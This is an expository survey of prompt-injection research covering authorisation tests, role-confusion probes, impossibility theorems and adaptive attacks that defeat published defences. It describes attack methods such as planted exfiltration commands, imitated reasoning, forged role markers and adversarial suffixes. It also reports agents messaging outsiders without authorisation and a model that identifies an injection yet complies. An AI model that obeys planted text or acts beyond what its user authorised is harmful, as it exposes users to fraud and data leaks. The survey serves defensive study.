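A sender whose identity is genuine may still ask for more than the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email and adds two requests. In one, the user is a company's chief lawyer, who lets paralegals use the assistant to log case updates. A paralegal asks it to update a case, but also to tell an outside lawyer that the wording of a contract is acceptable, which the user has not authorised.

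GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent, even though nobody was attacking the models. They had applied permission for one request to the other. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear rules from the user are an easy and effective remedy, but people often delegate tasks in vague terms.

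A further 300 conversations tested whether earlier permitted requests can make up for a vague delegation. The user let the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something else. When this was the colleague's first request after the delegation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 36.2 per cent. When it followed between one and ten permitted requests, the rates were 7.0, 24.2 and 24.5 per cent respectively. The earlier requests presumably showed the models what the user had meant. A label recording only the sender would have been the same for the permitted and unpermitted requests.

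### Two emails that look the same

From such cases Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. For the refund email, the argument has four premises:

1. Whether the assistant should pay depends on a fact outside the email, namely whether the head approved the refund.
2. An attacker can write the same email that an honest employee would write.
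3. The assistant cannot check the approval before it decides.
4. Its decision can depend only on what it observes.

It follows that the assistant must treat the honest and fraudulent emails alike. If it pays with probability p, then

$$P(\text{pays the fraudster})+P(\text{refuses the honest employee})=p+(1-p)=1$$

Refusing more often reduces the first error and increases the second by the same amount. The revised paper proves this for any pair of situations that look identical to the agent but call for different decisions. Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, so a human clerk who had the same email and couldn't phone to check it would face the same trade-off.

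The argument also covers claims about the user's interests. A sender may write that an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. A quick reply helps the user if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to prompt that reply.

A trade-off still leaves room for a sensible choice. Let q be the share of such emails that are fraudulent, L the loss from paying a fraudster and B the cost of refusing an honest employee. Paying is cheaper on average when qL < (1 − q)B, or

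$$q<\frac{B}{L+B}$$

With invented figures of £500 for L and £5 for B, the assistant should pay only if fewer than about one email in 100 is fraudulent. It can also ask the finance officer, which takes some of that person's time but may supply the missing fact.

### What verification changes

Designers can change only the third premise. Authenticating the sender helps against a stranger using an employee's name. But it doesn't show that the head of department approved the refund, so a dishonest employee could still send the email from a genuine account.

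Authenticating the approval goes further. The head could sign a statement naming the employee, the trip and the amount, or the application could look up the refund in the company's expense records. The assistant could then tell the honest case from the fraudulent one and pay only the honest one. The application could catch a forged message from the user in a similar way, by searching the user's sent mail for the original.

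Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this. Their proof doesn't apply to a pair of cases if a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent which action is appropriate, and it doesn't show that every application contains an indistinguishable pair. So the paper's title says only that agents "may" always fall for prompt injections.

Ordinary code has to perform the check and act on the result. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, the application supplied a genuine author or sender field, but a forged one in the text below it could mislead the model. Showing the model a verified name is therefore weaker protection than having a program compare that name with a list before it allows the payment.

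Verification also has limits, because companies have no record against which to check some claims, such as that a client is about to leave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that each mechanism covers only some of the claims an attacker can make. For payments, a company can refuse any request without a recorded approval. This blocks some honest employees at first, but the head of department can add the missing record. Unverifiable claims are a greater problem for an assistant that has to decide on its own which emails deserve a reply.

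A verified approval is information about source, since it confirms that a particular person authorised a particular payment. Source is still useful, but the application must also track what each source may authorise, which it can't do with a single label of trusted or untrusted.

### Where strict separation still fits

Shilov and colleagues reply that strict separation was only ever meant for tasks where outside content is "intended merely as data to process", such as summarising a web page or extracting facts from a document. They regard contextual integrity as a complement that deals with authorisation.

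The impossibility argument is weak for such tasks because it depends on there being an honest email that the agent should act on. If the user wants only a summary, the application can block all sending, whatever the email contains. In the paired-email test, withholding the sending tool from restrictive users' assistants would have reduced every unwanted send rate to zero. The application would have to decide whether to withhold the tool from the user's request alone, before the model read the email.

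Strict separation can make an agent worse at tasks that require it to use outside instructions. On AgentDyn, which tests such tasks, Shilov and colleagues' gates reduced attack success against Llama 3.3 70B from 18.5 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. SecAlign raised that share to 41.7 per cent in the same tests, with 5.4 per cent of attacks succeeding, so the effect on task completion depends on how a defence enforces the boundary. Chen and colleagues say their own method offers no protection when the agent itself must decide which input to follow.

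## Whether models perceive the source of text

When an agent obeys a command planted in a web page, its network may have represented the command as the user's, despite the tool tag, or it may have correctly represented the command as outside text and carried it out anyway. Ye and colleagues argue for the first explanation, which they call role confusion. Other researchers have found clear internal signs of an attack in models that still obeyed it, which suggests the second.

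A stronger signal of a text's source, such as a rotated embedding or an attention gate, should help with the first fault but may do little for the second.

### What behaviour can show

Many models fail to put the operator's instructions first even when nobody is attacking them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of incompatible instructions. For example, the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. The 1,200 prompts combine 100 everyday writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, and a program checks which instruction each reply satisfies.

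When the prompt contained only one of the two instructions, the models followed it 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time. When the two conflicted, the models' average rate of obeying the system message ranged from 9.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The full GPT-4o obeyed it slightly less often than GPT-4o mini.

A network that confused the two sources would produce such results, but so would one that represented both correctly but had little training in ranking them. Some failures came instead from the models' biases towards certain outputs. For instance, all six models favoured lower case over capitals when neither instruction had priority.

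The models' comments on the conflicts don't establish whether they perceive the source of text either. Llama 3.1 70B pointed out the contradiction in 20.3 per cent of its replies, more often than any other model. In those replies, it still followed the user more often than the system message. It had detected a conflict, but it may not have identified which instruction came from the operator. Geng and colleagues leave the underlying mechanism as an open question.

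Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training on an instruction hierarchy teaches a model to use the tags at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built like OpenAI's. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message, where it has no authority, or to the system message, where it does.

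| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The training had made the model less sensitive to the tag. The model would still have scored nearly perfectly on an ordinary security test, which puts attacks only in the user message. Refusing in the second case isn't clearly wrong, since the system message then contradicts itself, but a model that had learned to rely on tags should still have shown a difference between the two columns.

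Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues that a model learns instead of the tag. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for an instruction but the correct reply treated it as data. The model's resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10 to 90 per cent. But its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared.

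Adding swapped examples to the training removed that shortcut and revealed another. The model now prioritized whatever text was nearest the start of the prompt. In a simple password check, it resisted every attack, but fewer than half once the researchers put a few general sentences before the key instruction. Changing only the key instruction's position numbers also made the model give it less priority.

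The proposed remedy skips a few hundred position numbers between the system text and the user's text, so that each token's position helps indicate its source. Without the swapped examples, this raised Llama's resistance from 33 to 62 per cent on one set of attempts to extract the system message, but resistance to another set fell from 90 to 85 per cent.

Experiments like these show which features of a prompt affect a model's behaviour. They can't distinguish a model that uses position to identify the source of text from one that identifies the source correctly but still favours early instructions. Researchers have to examine the vectors inside the model to tell the two apart.

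### Probes that learn only the tag

Ye and colleagues train their role probes on neutral web text, because a probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn how each role sounds and ignore the tag. For each model, they take 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and wrap every passage in each role's tags in turn. The words are identical in all the copies, so a probe can only tell them apart by the effect of the tag. Where a chat format places one role's text later in the sequence, they add random filler to equalize the positions.

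For the vector h_t of a token in a middle layer, the probe computes the probability of each role r as

$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{\exp(w_r\cdot h_t+b_r)}{\sum_{r'}\exp(w_{r'}\cdot h_t+b_{r'})}$$

where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness".

The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned privately before each answer. The reasoning text scored 85 per cent on average for the reasoning role with the correct tags in place, and 83 per cent with every tag removed. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning text scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role and only 2 per cent for the user role.

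The probe's training data contained no conversations, so it could not have learned to recognize a style. Its scores could stay high without the reasoning tag only because the wording itself shifted the network's vectors in the same direction as the tag does.

A test closer to prompt injection used 200 real conversations and four models. It measured the Userness of the users' messages under user tags and again under tool tags.

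| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Tool role under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If tags determined the representation, the middle column would be close to zero.

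Position affects whether a model perceives text as system text, much as style does for other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged words at the start of a prompt scored nearly 100 per cent for the system role, while a correctly tagged system message inserted at position 100 scored about 5 per cent. This internal result parallels the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in model behaviour.

Ye and colleagues also applied the probes to 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, using the ratio of system to user scores to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens. Misrepresented roles therefore explain some of these failures but leave many unexplained.

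### From representation to obedience

A misrepresented role matters for security only if it affects what the model does. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command's wording the same but placed it inside 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain text that the user had written the command, some attributed it to a tool, and others contained no claim about its source.

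Over 1,000 trials, they measured the Userness of the command alone, before the agent had written anything. Attacks succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Frames that named the user made up about a quarter of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness.

Ye and colleagues tested whether those frames were simply better attacks, whatever the network represented, by running a regression that also included the role each frame claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01, so the odds of success were about $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$ times as high for each increase of 0.1 in Userness. This makes coincidence unlikely, but a frame could still affect Userness and obedience separately.

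Text that imitates a model's private reasoning also misleads models. Rewriting such text to remove that style cut its average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

The rewriting experiment shows that wording affects success, since the researchers changed the wording and kept the argument. It is weaker evidence that wording works by changing the represented role. In partial rewrites, the reasoning score and the success rate moved together. Altering only the sentence structure lowered the score on gpt-oss-20b from 79 to 42 per cent and the success rate from 61 to 26 per cent, while altering only the pronouns barely changed either. Lost persuasiveness probably doesn't explain the drop in success, because absurd arguments in the right style worked about as well as plausible ones. But a language model did the rewriting, and it may have changed other things that matter.

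A stricter experiment would keep the text fixed, shift the model's vectors along the direction the probe found, and test whether obedience changes. Ye and colleagues report no such test. The closest evidence comes from the ASIDE experiment described earlier, which gave planted instructions the embeddings meant for real ones. The model then carried out almost twice as many of them. In that model, at least, changing the source mark affected behaviour even though the words stayed the same.

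### Attacks that leave a trace and still succeed

The main evidence for the other explanation comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained linear probes on eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The probes detect, just before an agent replies, whether the latest tool result contains an injection. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all new to the probes.

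These signals were present even when the attack worked. For two of the models, the researchers had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded, and the probes still separated injected from clean tool results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap".

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0 per cent of those turns, the model named the risk in its written reasoning but did nothing to guard against it in its next action. This result is hard to explain as a failure to notice the injection. Similarly, in the OpenAI transcript quoted earlier, GPT-5.4 identified an injection and complied with it.

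Dong and colleagues also tried to close the gap by starting the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections whenever the probe fired. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The models could resist once warned, but they could have learned from the warning itself that an attack might be present, so the result doesn't prove that they were already representing the threat in a form they could use.

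Detecting an injection is also different from representing its source. Two of the models already contained the signal after pretraining, before any chat training, even though those versions received the conversations as plain text without role tags. The probes may therefore detect that a command is out of place in the surrounding text. An attacker can try to word a command so that it fits in better, but cannot change its role tag that way.

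A similar caution applies to *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a medical experiment on Gemma-3 that used a method for putting a model's internal state into words. Injections made the model leave disease out of its answers. A judge spotted one of these injections in 49 of 50 cases from the verbalised state and in 2 of 50 from the answer. The verbalised states described the reassuring tone that the injection had imposed, which is evidence of its effect rather than of its source.

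Conflicts between system and user messages also have measurable effects inside a model. *Who is In Charge?* (Siqi Zeng, 2025) expanded the *Control Illusion* prompts to 120,000 and measured how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first word of Llama 3.1 8B's reply. The instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6 per cent of system–user conflicts, compared with 16.4 per cent of conflicts where the text presented one instruction as the majority's choice. Yet the system message had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5 per cent of cases, while the majority's instruction had at least as much as the minority's in 71.0 per cent.

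Zeng interprets this as a conflict that the model detects but fails to resolve in the operator's favour. But opposing contributions don't show that the network represents which side is the operator's. Zeng also tried shifting the internal vectors to restore obedience to the system message. On the one question tested, the shift shortened the answer regardless of which role the request for a short answer came from.

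### Comparing the signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey ran both kinds of probe on the same 2,000 attacks, using two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They split the attacks into those the model obeyed and those it ignored, then measured how well each signal distinguished each group from 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives AUROCs for four of their five methods.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
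|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention leaving the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Score for the system role | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield, trained to detect injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the attacks that worked looked more like system text than those that failed, as role confusion predicts. PIShield's signal was weaker for successful attacks, which counts against the idea that recognising an injection has no effect on a model's behaviour. Attention tracked success best, probably because it measures where the model draws its information from just before it answers.

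The comparison has a serious limitation as a test of role tags. Gupta and Tembey put the user's task and the outside content in the same user message, separated by plain-text headings, so their results can't show whether a tool tag would have affected the role scores.

### How both findings could be true

A probe can report the wrong role even when the network has kept a perfect record of the tag. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network stores two numbers for each token:

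$$h=(t+3s,\;t)$$

Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers, t + 3s and t. Here t is 1 under a user tag and −1 under a tool tag, and s is 1 for text worded like a user's request and 0 for neutral text. Both numbers equal t on neutral text, so a probe trained only on neutral text would weight them equally, giving a score of 2t + 3s. A planted command that is worded like a user's request but has a tool tag scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the probe classifies it as user text. But the second number is still −1, and a later layer could use it to reject the command.

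Ye and colleagues therefore show that style outweighs tags along the directions their probes use. An intact record of the tag may still exist elsewhere in the network. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on text in which style and tag vary independently. If models that obey injections do have such a record, the fault lies in how later layers use it. The agent trials suggest that gpt-oss-20b's behaviour follows the direction that mixes tag and style, whether or not a cleaner record exists.

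Attention gates change the network without changing the text. Shilov and colleagues trained role probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without their gates, then applied the probes to AgentDojo tasks. The original model represented much of the tool output under the wrong role. With the gates, the probes identified tool output far more accurately across the layers, and the Userness of planted instructions fell. The gated model also resisted more attacks.

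Shilov and colleagues claim only a correlation. Their gates reduce how much most attention heads draw from untrusted text, which could keep the model from obeying that text regardless of the role the network represents it as having. The probes may also have learned to detect the gates, because tool text also passed through the untrusted channel during probe training. Still, the lower Userness shows that a signal the attacker cannot edit can partly offset user-like wording.

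### What larger models would settle

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and used the smallest for all 1,000 agent trials. In their extended write-up, they add that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well along a linear direction, but fewer separated private reasoning well. The separation was unusually clear in gpt-oss-20b, so the tomato conversation may be a favourable example.

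Leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. Ye and colleagues think they do so by discounting any reasoning that sounds unlike their own, rather than by correctly representing its source. If so, this defence may also lead a model to stop acting on its own reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable explanation of what the model does. The high resistance OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 is consistent with this account, but also with the model having learned to use the tags.

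Researchers could test the larger open models now, since Dong and colleagues have read the internal activity of Kimi-K3 and the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. They could sort each planted command into one of four cases by running role probes on the same attacks.

| Network represents the command as | Model obeys | Model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| User text | Role confusion | Another defence worked, such as recognising the attack |
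| Tool text | The source has too little influence on behaviour | Separation by source may be working |

If most successful attacks fell in the top row, the natural remedy would be stronger source signals. If most fell in the bottom row, better marking would not fix the main fault, and it would make more sense to work on training the model how to act or on enforcement outside the model. Changing the role representation while keeping the text fixed would then show whether that representation causes the model to obey.

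Only developers can run such probes on their closed models, but outsiders can still apply a version of Wang and colleagues' swap test. They can put the same harmless request in a tool result and then in the user's message. If the model consistently carries out the request only when it is in the user's message, with the words and positions otherwise matched, its network must represent the difference and use it. If the model treats both alike, the network may not represent the difference, or may represent it without using it.

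## Whether the model itself can give a guarantee

Tests and probes cannot give a guarantee against every text an outsider could write, because they cover only the texts that researchers try. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar, June 2026) argues that no model can give such a guarantee while it processes trusted and untrusted text through one shared representation. On this view, better training can reduce failures, but complete protection needs a different architecture or controls outside the model.

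### Same meaning, same decision

The proof concerns a property called semantic-faithful control. It covers decisions about refusing a request, calling a tool, choosing which policy applies and writing to memory. These may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. Let s be the trusted instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. Y is the model's probability distribution over actions, and Π keeps only the part of it that concerns those decisions. The property requires, for all such texts,

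$$u\equiv u'\;\Longrightarrow\;\Pi\,Y(s,u)=\Pi\,Y(s,u')$$

Pant and colleagues treat two texts as equivalent if they differ only in encoding. For example, one text might have some letters replaced with lookalikes from another alphabet, be written in base64 (a code that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols), or end with a meaningless string of tokens.

Having this property is different from being immune to prompt injection. If an email told an assistant to forward a file to a stranger, an assistant that obeyed the email in every encoding would satisfy the equation. Another assistant could violate the equation without ever obeying an injection, for example if it paid an invoice written in plain text but couldn't read the same invoice in base64 and so didn't pay it. A proof about this property therefore doesn't, on its own, establish the paper's corollary that perfect injection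 prevention is impossible.

The property is also very strict, because it requires equal probabilities. A model that had a one in a million chance of calling a tool for one spelling and a two in a million chance for another would violate it. A clerk who was slightly less likely to approve a badly typed request than a neat one would also violate it, even if nobody had deceived the clerk. A company would usually accept a weaker property, such as a very low probability of an unauthorised action in any encoding.

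Existing models violate the property in ways that matter. Pant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, in which adding a meaningless suffix to a request made several models comply instead of refusing. The study shows a fault in those particular models, while the theorem covers every model of the same general design.

### Guessing where a vector came from

The proof's first step asks how well anyone could tell, from a vector inside the network, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If half the vectors come from each, the lowest possible error rate is

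$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For each token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the paper takes the smaller of its frequencies in published system prompts and in user messages. These add up to 0.517, and TV is one minus that sum, or 0.483. The error rate is then ½ × 0.517, or about 26 per cent, which is the lowest possible for anyone guessing a token's source from its embedding alone.

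But a model can use more than each token's own embedding. The word "you" has the same embedding under a system tag and a tool tag, but after one layer of attention its vector can also contain information from the tag. The proof requires the two distributions to overlap for these contextual vectors too, which the paper assumes but does not show.

Another theorem undercuts that assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer with smooth components produces different last-token vectors for different prompts, except at weight settings that have probability zero under ordinary random initialisation and training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a vector.

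In a model that generates text from left to right, the vector at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so the result holds at every position. If outsiders cannot forge role tags, that text includes a reliable tag for the current passage. The vector then determines which channel the token came through, so TV is 1 and the error formula gives zero.

This rescue fails if the application joins its texts without reserved markers. The two office emails at the start, for example, produced identical prompts, so no analysis of the vectors could tell them apart. It also fails if outsiders can forge the markers. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) studies that risk for companies that run open models themselves and insert outside text before the tokeniser runs. The threat it describes does not apply to hosted services that reject reserved markers in users' text. Pant and colleagues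 treat such markers as forgeable in general, which is too broad.

Even if zero error is possible in principle, the network may not be able to use the information easily. Two vectors may differ by a tiny amount, and storing their numbers with fewer bits can make them identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) therefore measures how far apart the vectors are, separately from whether they differ at all.

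To support their assumption, Pant and colleagues compared 300 instruction texts with 300 user texts inside Llama 3.1 8B. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, and they concluded that the distributions overlap throughout. The statistic cannot show this, because two distributions concentrated on single points, one kernel width apart, have a discrepancy of $\sqrt{2(1-e^{-1/2})}\approx0.89$ although they don't overlap at all. The two sets also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source.

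Even a perfect record of source would not guarantee the property, because the equation compares two untrusted texts. A model could correctly label both as coming from an email and still fail to detect that the base64 version means the same as the plain one.

### Influence and endless rewordings

The second step follows untrusted text into the model's decisions. At a position c where the model makes a decision, attention collects a trusted part and an untrusted part:

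$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}a_{cj}v_j+\sum_{j\in U}a_{cj}v_j$$

Here T and U are the positions of trusted and untrusted tokens. An ordinary transformer gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so an email in the prompt always contributes to the second sum. This step is sound, but it shows only that the email influences the calculation, not that the model obeys commands in it. Suppose a model calls a tool only when some internal score is above zero. The user's request leaves the score at −4, and a command in the email raises it to −3. The score is still below zero, so the model doesn't call the tool.

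The paper's own experiment had a similar outcome. The researchers tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The injections changed the length and wording of some replies, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that these changes do not directly violate their property, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

The third step is that developers can train or test a model on only some of the enormous number of equivalent versions of a text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>510</sup> possible sequences of 100 tokens. Good behaviour on the tested versions doesn't prove good behaviour on the rest. This is true, but it applies to any system that people check only by trying examples.

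The proof also concludes that the equation "fails" for an untested version, which doesn't follow. A network trained on a few thousand sums might have learned addition, and would then get the other sums right too. Testing could not certify this, but analyzing the network's weights might.

The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that examples alone cannot certify how an ordinary transformer will treat every possible text. This still matters to anyone buying such a model, because analysing billions of weights is far harder than running a benchmark.

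### Which designs escape

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from the theorem. The first uses separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface. The second uses hard masks to stop untrusted text from affecting the decision. The third uses an outside policy engine, such as the one in CaMeL, to make the decision instead of the model. An exemption means only that the proof doesn't apply, so each design still needs its own evidence of safety.

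They also exempt source tags that outsiders cannot write and that survive unchanged through every layer, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE doesn't fit that description, because later layers can partly undo its rotation. Outside text still influences decisions, and the model learns what the rotation means from a finite set of examples, so the second and third steps apply to ASIDE in full.

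Soft gates come closer to the exemption because they act in every layer, but they only weaken the influence of outside text. *Origin Is All You Need* sets the goal that outside text should never act as an instruction, even if it still influences the model in other ways. The gate does not enforce that distinction, so the argument applies to this design too.

| Design | Can outside text reach the decision? | Does the argument apply? |
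|---|---|---|
| Role tags | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated embeddings | Yes | Yes, despite the exemption for ASIDE |
| Soft gates | Yes, with less weight | Yes |
| Hard mask around the decision | No | No |
| Separate encoders | Only through a restricted interface | No |
| Outside policy engine | Only through values that the policy checks | No |

A hard mask is more difficult to build than it appears in the table, because the model still has to read the email to summarise it. A workable version would need one computation that decides whether the assistant may send anything and cannot attend to the email, and another that attends to the email and writes the summary. Most agents lack this separation because they generate tool calls and text in the same stream of tokens.

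### Proofs about filters and about agents

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every output safe.

Suppose prompts have danger scores that vary smoothly from 0 to 1, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those with scores arbitrarily close to 0.5. If small changes to a prompt produce only small changes in the filter's output, the filter must also leave some prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. Under further conditions, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after filtering.

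Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, but real filters may not meet its conditions, because prompts consist of discrete tokens and a filter can block one prompt while passing a very similar one. They explicitly leave open what training, new architectures and output checks can achieve.

Positive guarantees also exist, for agents with restrictions outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares a real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if attackers can learn from it only what they could have learned from the imaginary one. An assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, because the user intended that disclosure.

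When the agent first reads untrusted text, ordinary code can permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call. The paper proves that every plan then passes, however readily the model obeys injected instructions. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets. The drawback is that the agent can't use those tools afterwards, even for the user's own task.

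*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) applies the same comparison to actions. For example, an agent has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If a planted line changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes, because the imaginary agent would have made the same payment for an ordinary invoice naming Mallory. The agent fails if a planted line makes it send Mallory a second payment, because no invoice would make the imaginary agent pay twice.

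An agent could satisfy semantic-faithful control by making the second payment in every encoding, so Dongol's standard is closer to what people mean by preventing injection. But an agent that meets Dongol's standard could still pay a fraudulent invoice. Stopping that payment requires facts from outside the email, which is the problem Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise.

### No guarantee, low reliability, no progress

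The theorem does not imply that models will never be reliable or that training them is pointless, although people can easily read it that way. Pant and colleagues themselves reject the claim that training is pointless, and they recommend several layers of imperfect defences. Attack rates fell after training, rotation and gating, which is direct evidence of improvement.

They are less careful about reliability, predicting that defences inside a shared representation "will continue to be circumvented". The theorem doesn't establish this. In its numerical version, the error in identifying the source is at least ½(1 − δ), where δ is the smallest total variation distance an attacker can achieve. If δ were 0.9999, the minimum error would be 0.005 per cent. A mistake about the source also need not lead to a harmful action. They expect δ to fall as attackers use more computing power, but they don't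 prove it.

Some defences come with a bound on the probability of failure instead. *CausalArmor* (2026) looks for passages of untrusted text that have an unusually strong effect on a proposed action, and cleans them before the agent acts. Under two assumptions, it derives

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})\le T\,|\mathcal Y_{\mathrm{mal}}|\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where T is the number of steps and |𝒴<sub>mal</sub>| the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when no attack is present, and γ is the margin that cleaning adds. With invented values of 10 steps, 100 harmful actions and a total margin of 14, the bound is about 0.08 per cent. With a margin of 6 it is about 2.5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. An attacker would look for text that the cleaning step misses, which would break the assumption behind γ.

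*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a similar kind of bound for a jailbreak defence that makes random changes to the prompt. An earlier proof assumed that enough changes always disable an attack, and the new one allows for a small chance that they don't.

Even a low failure rate may not protect a system from someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

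$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Attackers who learn from each failure can do better than this.

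## How defences fare against adaptive attackers, and their cost

Many of the success rates given so far come from fixed lists of attacks that aren't tailored to the defence. Real attackers can choose what to send. If a defence stops 98 of 100 listed injections, the attack success rate is 2 per cent, but an attacker who can try all 100 will find the two that work and use only those. An adaptive attacker can also write new injections.

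### Twelve defences that had looked secure

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team had four methods of attack: optimisation with access to the model's internals, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they expected to work best. They adapted existing ideas to the defence and ran them with plenty of computing power.

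Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The table gives the results of automated attacks on nine of these.

| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Separate detector | above 90% |
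| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1 per cent for the first two defences and 2 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The tenth defence, a detector called DataSentinel, failed in every case. The remaining two, which mainly address jailbreaks, let through at least 98 per cent of the strongest attacks.

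Keeping a defence secret would not have helped much. The automated search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without using any information about how it works. On a selected set of scenarios, people did better than the search: the contest's participants together succeeded in all of them, compared with 69 per cent for the search.

The team mostly tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They are also a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes, because the team aimed to find out whether each defence could fail at all. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

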